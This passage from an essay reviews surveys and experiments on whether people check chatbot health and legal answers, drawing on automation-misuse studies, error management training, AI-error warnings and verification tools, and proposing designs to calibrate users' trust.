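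The estimate also depends on how researchers word the question. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, asked 3,488 adults in June about eight specific reasons for using chatbots for health, and 34% reported at least one. Use may have grown in four months, but some people who use a chatbot to understand a blood test probably wouldn't call that medical advice.

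| Reason for using a chatbot for health | Share of all adults | Share of those who use chatbots for health (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| To get information quickly | 28% | 82% |
| To find out what is causing symptoms | 25% | 74% |
| To get information at little or no cost | 22% | 65% |
| To learn more about a doctor's diagnosis | 22% | 65% |
| To help decide whether to see a doctor | 15% | 44% |

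The stakes differ a lot between these uses. Someone who asks what a diagnosis means has already seen a doctor, so a poor answer may do little harm. But a poor answer could lead someone who is deciding whether to see a doctor at all to stay at home with a serious illness.

Of the people who used chatbots for health, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and 5% not too helpful or not at all helpful. The small share of low ratings suggests that users rarely caught serious medical errors, but they may have missed some, and disappointed users may have quit. Kikuchi and colleagues don't report how often people checked the answers or whether they had seen a chatbot make mistakes, so the ratings can't show whether people's trust was justified.

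Most adults who were wary of AI did not use chatbots for health. Among those who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, 21% did, compared with 60% of those who were more excited than concerned.

People can be cautious about AI without having learned it from everyday errors of their own. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), who ran the February survey for Pew, asked people who didn't use chatbots why not. The most common major reason was lack of interest, at six in ten, followed by concerns about data privacy and accuracy. Since these people don't use chatbots, many must have formed their doubts about accuracy from the news or from friends.

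### Fewer checks and fewer followers

The most direct figures on checking come from Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*. In May 2024, they surveyed 297 people from several countries, recruited through a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants reported which kinds of online sources they had used for health in the past year, and for each kind, whether they had cross-checked the information and whether they had followed it.

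Only 63 participants had used a chatbot for health. Of these, 12 (19%) had cross-checked its answers and 30 (48%) had followed them. Both rates were lower than those for search engines, health websites, forums and social media, although people checked health apps and voice assistants even less.

The low rates of checking and following need to be interpreted together. People who doubt a chatbot's suggestion and do nothing have no reason to look it up, but they count as not having checked, as do people who act on it straight away. The published percentages don't show how many people were in each group, so it's unclear how far the low rate of checking reflects neglect or the low rate of following reflects caution.

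The totals do limit how many people could have followed advice without checking it. Of the 63 chatbot users, 12 checked the advice and 30 followed it. Between 18 and 30 users (29% to 48%) therefore followed it without checking: 18 if all 12 who checked also followed it, and 30 if none of them did. By the same reasoning, between 21 and 33 neither checked nor followed it. The table gives the corresponding limits for the other sources.

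| Source | Checked | Followed | Followed without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 49% | 63% | 14% to 51% |
| Health websites | 31% | 65% | 34% to 65% |
| Social media | 36% | 50% | 13% to 50% |
| Health forums | 23% | 58% | 36% to 58% |
| Chatbots | 19% | 48% | 29% to 48% |

The ranges overlap, so chatbot users may have been either more or less careless than people who used search engines. Both caution and neglect could be common among chatbot users. At least 18 people acted on unchecked advice, and at least 21 neither acted nor checked, though some of those may only have wanted to understand something.

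People also asked chatbots and search engines about different things. Of the chatbot users, 27% had asked about medication, compared with 51% of search engine users. Diet and fitness came up about equally often with both. A stretching routine needs less checking than a dose, so lower stakes could explain some of the difference in checking. The survey included only 63 chatbot users, so their true rate of checking could be anywhere from about 11% to 30%. The survey is more than two years old, and its participants were probably more comfortable with technology than most people.

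### The same people, with more at stake

In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, about three-quarters of people said they check AI output at least some of the time. That is far more than the 19% who checked health answers, but the two surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap doesn't show that people check less when their health is involved. To see whether stakes make someone more careful, we need to know how often the same person checks health answers and everyday ones.

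Yun and Bickmore's figures on chatbot use are the closest evidence. Of their 297 participants, all of whom had looked for health information online, 77% had used ChatGPT for some purpose in the past year, but only 21% had used any chatbot for health. Many people therefore used a chatbot for other things but took their medical questions elsewhere. They may trust AI less with medicine, or they may never have thought of changing their habits, since 98% of participants used search engines for health. *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews, ChatGPT* cites a larger American survey in which 62% of those who used language models for health still usually went to a search engine first.

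There is little sign that bad experiences drove people away from ChatGPT. Of the 74 participants who had not used it in the past year and gave reasons, 34 said they had no need for it, the most common reason. Eleven said they didn't trust AI, and only three mentioned earlier answers that had disappointed them. It may be that few people quit over an error in 2024, or disappointed users may have sensibly kept using ChatGPT for less important questions.

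People with a more positive attitude to AI were slightly less likely to cross-check health information and slightly more likely to follow it, whichever sources they used. Both correlations were weak (0.13 in size), and a survey taken at one point in time can't show whether the attitude came first.

Researchers could settle the question by following the same users for several weeks and recording what they asked, which answers they checked, and which errors they caught. If everyday errors teach caution, people who catch more of them should later check more of their medical answers, even among people who started out equally trusting. Ryser and colleagues asked users whether they had seen hallucinations, and Yun and Bickmore asked whether they checked health advice, but neither team examined whether the two were related.

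### Why do people skip the check?

Someone who acts on an unchecked legal or medical answer may never have learned that AI makes such mistakes. Or they may have learned this but not applied it, or decided that an imperfect answer is better than paying or waiting for help. The evidence suggests that the explanation varies from person to person.

Willison quotes the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, who points out that most people in the United States can't afford a lawyer, so it is no surprise that they turn to free or cheap AI. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) adds that people without a lawyer lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. The cost of a lawyer explains why they ask a chatbot, but filing an unchecked citation isn't a reasoned choice if they don't know the risk. As in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, someone who never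 gets feedback has little reason to suspect the source.

Ignorance is now a poor explanation for lawyers' AI errors. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports a ruling in which a judge wrote that not knowing the risks of AI "is no longer an excuse". The chair of an AI subcommittee and the lawyers who had already paid a fine knew those risks. They knew everything they could have learned from everyday errors, and more, but they did not act on it.

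Some of them may have decided that checking wasn't worth the time. Vaquill put the median penalty at $3,000 in the American lawyers' cases with a dollar figure, including awards of the other side's legal fees. Suppose a brief contains one citation, with a 10% chance of being false. If the court were certain to catch a false citation, filing it unchecked would cost the lawyer $300 on average, far more than looking it up. If the court caught only one in twenty, the average cost would be $15, or three minutes of work at $300 an hour. A lawyer who thought only about fines might not bother to check. Possible damage to the lawyer's reputation and the client's case makes checking much more worthwhile, but both are easy to ignore until they happen.

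Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes similar evidence from research on service workers who didn't validate AI-generated content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. These workers may still know that the AI makes mistakes.

Cost matters to a minority of people who use AI for health information. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports a West Health and Gallup survey in which 27% of recent users said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14% said they couldn't. More than half said they used AI before or after seeing a doctor. Users who show the chatbot's answer to their doctor can have it checked more reliably than they could with any search engine.

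Kikuchi and colleagues found that 48% of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults. We would expect the reverse if people turned to chatbots mainly because they couldn't afford doctors. But richer Americans also use chatbots more in general, so cost may still be a reason for some people. Chatbots are available at any hour, and more people in the same survey cited speed than cost as a reason for using them.

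Following a chatbot can be the right decision for someone who has no other help. In Microsoft's tests, the AI system made better diagnoses than general physicians, and even a weaker chatbot may be better than guessing. But while a doctor's fee or a long wait is a reason to ask a chatbot, it doesn't justify skipping a free check such as reading the medicine packet.

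## Can people be taught the lesson deliberately?

The woman noticed her chatbot's mistake because she happened to know the film, and nobody suggested what the mistake might mean for a dose. A trainer could choose the mistakes in advance, make sure people noticed them and explain what they meant. Psychologists have tried this with people who supervise automated machinery. They can plant a failure during training and then see whether trainees check the machine's later advice.

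### Watching the machine fail

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 23 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the aid's output by clicking on gauges and graphs.

The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. In training, about half of the students had an aid that raised no alarm for two of ten faults, and an experimenter told them afterwards which faults they had overlooked. For the other students, the aid handled all ten faults correctly. Everyone then worked through 14 more faults. The aid raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

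| | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks for information per minute when no alarm was showing | 14 | 19 |
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The warning alone did little until the aid failed during the test. After that failure, the students who had only been warned did about as well as the others. So the students who saw failures in training learned no more than they would have from a failure on the job, but they learned it earlier. That matters when the first failure on the job could hurt somebody.

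Students who had seen the aid miss faults looked harder for missed faults, but they followed the wrong diagnosis as often as everyone else. A group of 23 is too small to rule out a modest difference, but an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe found a similarly narrow effect. Trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards, but didn't look any harder for faults when the aid gave no alarm.

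A chatbot can fail in both ways. It might give the woman the wrong dose, which is like a wrong diagnosis, or omit that her son's cough syrup contains the same drug as his fever medicine, which is like a missed alarm. Someone who has only caught chatbots making false statements may learn to check those statements without thinking about what was left out.

Bahner and colleagues consider this specificity desirable, because the students kept their trust in one function separate from their trust in another. But it means trainers have to show people a failure of every function. They could do that for an aid with two functions, but hardly for a chatbot that people use for hundreds of things. Distrust did spread between gauges in the drone experiments, and a little carried over between tasks in Biswas and colleagues' study. But the gauges' aids all did the same job, whereas raising an alarm and explaining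 a fault are different jobs.

The students took the test straight after their training. In a similar experiment, 45 people trained for three and a half hours and came back a week later for a three-hour test. Those who had trained with an aid that missed faults still relied on it heavily when it misdiagnosed a fault. The training had also given the groups different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the test.

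### A habit that outlasted the distrust

Planted failures work better when the later failure is the same kind. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested 88 students on a version of the same spacecraft. The aid's first diagnosis was wrong for half of them. Everyone then saw 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

Of the students who had seen the early failure, 4.5% followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of the rest. The number of correct diagnoses in between made no clear difference. Students who had seen the failure lost trust in the aid and took about 20 correct diagnoses to regain it. They also looked at 97% of the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92% for the other students, and this gap did not shrink as their trust recovered.

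In several earlier experiments, people said they had lost trust in the machine but kept using it. Here, participants' trust came back but their behaviour stayed changed, so a researcher who had asked only about trust would have concluded that the lesson had worn off.

These students were unusually well prepared because they had to pass a test of diagnosing faults without the aid before taking part. That may explain why so few followed the wrong advice. Students in the alarm experiment checked only about 60% of the relevant readings. The difference in the later experiment was also only 2 people against 9, and everything happened within one session on one task.

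Even a thorough check can fail. Eleven students followed the final wrong diagnosis, and five of them had opened every reading that could have exposed it. Four of those five couldn't correctly report what they had just looked at. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The woman could miss an error the same way if she glances at the packet with the chatbot's figure already in mind. She would be safer reading the packet first and then comparing it with the chatbot's figure.

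### Practising with errors

Trainees in the spacecraft experiments learned about one machine, whereas error management training aims to make people better at handling unfamiliar problems. Keith and Frese's *Effectiveness of Error Management Training* combined 24 studies of this training, covering 2,183 participants, most of whom were learning to use software.

The trainer gives people basic information and difficult tasks, but no instructions for solving the tasks, so they are bound to make errors. The trainer also tells them to welcome their errors, with slogans such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!" The comparison groups either followed step-by-step instructions that kept them from making errors, or explored the software without being encouraged to make errors.

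The table gives the results as *d*, the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. The last column converts *d* into the share of the comparison group that an average trainee would outscore, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

| What the studies tested | *d* | Share of comparison group outscored |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes together | 0.44 | 67% |
| Later tasks similar to the trained ones | 0.20 | 58% |
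| Later tasks that needed new solutions | 0.80 | 79% |

Practising with errors helped most on the new tasks. Someone who has followed good instructions can repeat the procedure on a similar task, so that practice adds little there. When the procedure no longer fits, people who have practised recovering from errors have an advantage. Keith and Frese suggest that these people have learned to stay calm and think about what went wrong. The error-trained groups did no better than the comparison groups during training, so anyone judging the method by performance in training would have missed the benefit.

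The new tasks were not very different from the training tasks, which weakens what would otherwise be the best evidence that everyday errors prepare people for situations unlike the original one. Of the 24 studies, 21 taught software or database searching, and a new task was usually an unfamiliar problem of the same general sort, learned and tested in the same setting. A recipe and a tenancy agreement differ far more than that. The figures for similar and new tasks also come from different studies, which may have differed in other ways.

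The trainees also made the errors themselves, and the studies measured how well they could do the work, not how well they could judge when to rely on a machine. The benefit may also depend on clear feedback, which software usually gives by showing people the result of a mistake, such as a table in the wrong place. The benefit was 0.56 for tasks with clear feedback, while studies of tasks with unclear feedback showed no reliable benefit, though the difference between the two groups of studies was uncertain (*p* = 0.08). Most wrong answers from a chatbot give a beginner no clearer feedback than the tasks in the second group.

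Errors helped people with new problems here, but a missed alarm didn't make the spacecraft students more careful about diagnoses. One possible reason is that the spacecraft students only had to notice the failures, while error management training tells people to expect errors of all kinds and to think about each one. That encouragement itself seems to help, since trainees who received it did slightly better than people who explored just as freely without it (*d* = 0.19).

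A chatbot course based on this idea would show people the wrong film credit, then ask how the chatbot could sound so certain and where else they might hear the same certainty. Nobody in these studies tried that, so it's a guess that the questions would help people apply the lesson more widely.

People may be able to learn from errors without making them. Keith and Frese describe a study in which Joung and colleagues trained firefighters with stories about past fires. Those whose stories included the commander's mistakes later spotted more problems in new scenarios than those who read only success stories. A chatbot course could similarly use the court cases that chatbots invented as exercises, since publicity alone did not stop some lawyers from filing more of them.

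### Telling people instead

A warning is far easier to give than a training session. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested whether a warning can stop people from following bad advice. Participants played doctors who diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether pictures of tissue contained more dark or light cells. An AI suggested an answer for 60 pictures, and was wrong on the ten in which one particular colour had a narrow majority. Participants then judged 25 more pictures without the AI.

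In the first experiment, 175 students were told either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The other two experiments, with 198 and 243 people, used a general warning that AI can make mistakes and be biased. The table shows how often people were wrong about the kind of picture that the AI misjudged. Figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

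| Experiment | What people heard | Errors with the AI | Errors afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

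The warning clearly helped in the second experiment. In the first, people who heard "20% wrong" did better than those who heard nothing, but the difference was reliable only in the second half of the AI-assisted pictures. The two ways of stating that figure did not produce reliably different results. In the third experiment, the warning made no significant difference while people were using the AI. Vicente and Matute argue that it still protected people afterwards, because the warned group then did about as well as people who had never seen the AI, while the unwarned group did worse. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly then either.

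The warnings don't seem to have worked by improving people's estimates of the AI's accuracy. Its true error rate was about 17%. In the first experiment, the students who had heard nothing estimated it at 22%, closer than those who had heard "20% wrong" (27%) or "80% correct" (35%), yet they followed the most bad advice. In the third experiment, more than 80% of people with the AI said they had noticed it making errors, and average estimates of its error rate were about 20%, but people still followed it on about a third of the pictures it got wrong.

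In the first two experiments, the warnings made people more accurate as well as less trusting of the AI, and people didn't lose accuracy on pictures where the AI was right. But participants could judge most of the pictures correctly without help, so someone who ignored the AI completely would have done well. The experiments therefore couldn't show much of the harm that excessive distrust might do.

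### When people can't tell which advice is bad

*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) used tasks that people found harder. Its 131 participants sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to learn from examples, or decided whether pictures were photographs or AI-generated. They first worked alone, then in a later session received advice they believed came from an AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then 75%, 60% and 45%, and finally 90% again.

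All participants heard that the AI was good but could make errors. One group also heard that human intuition was useful for spotting those errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

The extra advice did not make people more accurate. Peters and Scharlau measured how well people could tell the two categories apart, on a scale where zero means guessing. The AI's advice raised the score by 0.85 in the cautious group and 0.89 in the other. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cautious group's scores fell slightly less (0.64 compared with 0.68), but that difference could be chance. When it was right, the cautious group gained slightly less from it, and that difference was less likely to be chance. Any reduction in overreliance therefore came with more underreliance. Overall, the two groups accepted almost the same share of the AI's advice, 77%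 and 78%.

The results also varied between versions of the experiment. The cautious instruction seemed to help with shapes in the laboratory but to hurt with the same shapes online. It made little difference with photographs in either setting.

A little algebra shows why a general warning can fail. Suppose it makes someone set aside a share *s* of the AI's answers, at random, and use her own judgment instead. If the AI is right with probability *p* and she is right with probability *q*, her accuracy changes by

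*s*(*q* − *p*).

Working alone, Peters and Scharlau's participants scored about as well as someone who is right 68% of the time, while the AI was right about 80% of the time over the whole session. Ignoring an extra tenth of its advice at random would therefore have lowered their accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. On the pictures the AI got wrong in Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people working alone were right 96% of the time, so almost any extra doubt about the AI's advice helped.

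If the person looks up those answers in a reliable source instead, her accuracy changes by

*s*(1 − *p*),

which can't be negative. With *p* at 80%, checking a tenth of the answers gains two points. A warning that sends the woman to the medicine packet will help her, but one that leaves her to guess the dose herself could make things worse.

Peters and Scharlau also expected the stretch of bad advice to teach people something. It lowered people's reported trust by similar amounts in both groups. But once the advice was good again, they performed no better with the AI than they had before the bad stretch, despite having seen dozens of errors. This was probably because they often couldn't tell which advice was wrong, whereas the spacecraft trainees had an experimenter to tell them. The result fits what Jones and colleagues found with and without feedback, and it means that seeing more errors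 doesn't train people unless somebody points the errors out.

### Giving people a way to check

A verification tool can point out a chatbot's errors. McVerry describes how Liao and Sundar tested one with 477 people who believed they were trying a new health assistant. Each person submitted one question from a list, and the chatbot's answer included false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

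Some people saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had a button that let them see whether evidence supported the answer, and they were either free to skip it or had to click it to continue. A final group had neither. Nearly half of the people who could skip the button clicked it. The icon alone didn't reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and they were also less likely to believe the false claim.

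Nearly half of the participants clicked the button to check the answer, a much higher share than the 19% of chatbot users in Yun and Bickmore's survey who cross-checked health answers. The comparison is loose because the survey asked about a year of real use, while the participants here had one answer with an unfamiliar button beside it. But the button also made checking much easier, and so worthwhile at much lower stakes. Someone who weighed the effort of checking against the risk of a wrong answer would click on almost any health answer, so it is still striking that more than half did not.

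Some of the effect may come from who chose to click, since people who already doubted the answer had more reason to verify it. The compulsory button avoids this problem, but McVerry doesn't report results for the two buttons separately. In addition, every answer in the experiment was partly false, so a tool that just made people suspicious of all answers would have looked successful. A good tool should also raise trust in correct answers, and testing that would require a mix of true and false ones.

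The accuracy of the checking tool matters too. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* checked their citations by asking ChatGPT. A verification button that runs the same model again may repeat the same mistake, and the user will then trust the answer more than if she had never checked.

### Making trust more specific

A general warning applies equally to every answer, as does a button under every reply. Designers could instead try to show people where a particular chatbot is weak, or where a mistake would have serious consequences. The table lists three such designs, with invented messages. All three are proposals, though researchers have tested simpler versions of two.

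| Design | What the woman might see | Nearest test |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability for each kind of task | "Film credits: 98% right. Children's doses: 80% right." | Vicente and Matute gave one figure for the whole AI |
| Record of checked answers | "You have checked 12 film answers and no medical ones." | None among these studies |
| Prompt when stakes are high | "Check this dose against the packet before you use it." | The compulsory button that McVerry describes, which did not depend on the stakes |

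Vicente and Matute's AI was wrong about 17% of the time overall, but it was wrong on every picture of one kind and right on all the others. An overall error rate could not have helped participants decide which pictures to doubt. They would have known exactly when to ignore the AI if they had been told that it misjudged pictures with a narrow majority of one colour.

Real chatbots' errors don't fall so neatly into categories. A figure for "medicine" would combine questions about common painkillers with questions about rare drugs, and might reassure people most about the questions the chatbot answers worst. The figures would also need updating with every new model. But companies could collect the hundreds of checked answers needed for each category, which no single user can do.

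People might also misread a low figure. When Li and colleagues told users that an AI overstated its confidence, the users rejected more of its good suggestions along with the bad ones. A display that shows a figure of 80% for doses might lead the woman to ignore a correct warning about a dose, so it would have to distinguish between using an answer and taking a warning seriously.

A record of checked answers would help keep people from counting unchecked answers as successes. If the app showed the woman that she had checked twelve film answers and no medical ones, she could see that she had learned very little from months of use about how reliable it was on doses. The record would be less useful as an estimate of accuracy. An app that displayed "100% correct" after five medical answers would do more harm than one that displayed nothing.

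Prompts shown when the stakes are high rely least on people's memories. The woman wouldn't need to recall the film mistake at three in the morning, or work out that it applied to medicine, because the reminder would appear beside the dose. That avoids the problem of far transfer, at least in cases the chatbot can recognize. A question about a child's medicine would be easy to spot, but it would be harder to detect that a question about notice periods came from someone about to sign a document with a year's rent at stake.

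The prompts would also have to be rare, or people might learn to skip them like any other needless warning. A test could show one group prompts on every answer, a second group prompts only on answers about doses, contracts and large payments, and a third group none. After several weeks, researchers could plant a wrong dose in a simulated emergency and count how many people in each group checked the medicine packet.
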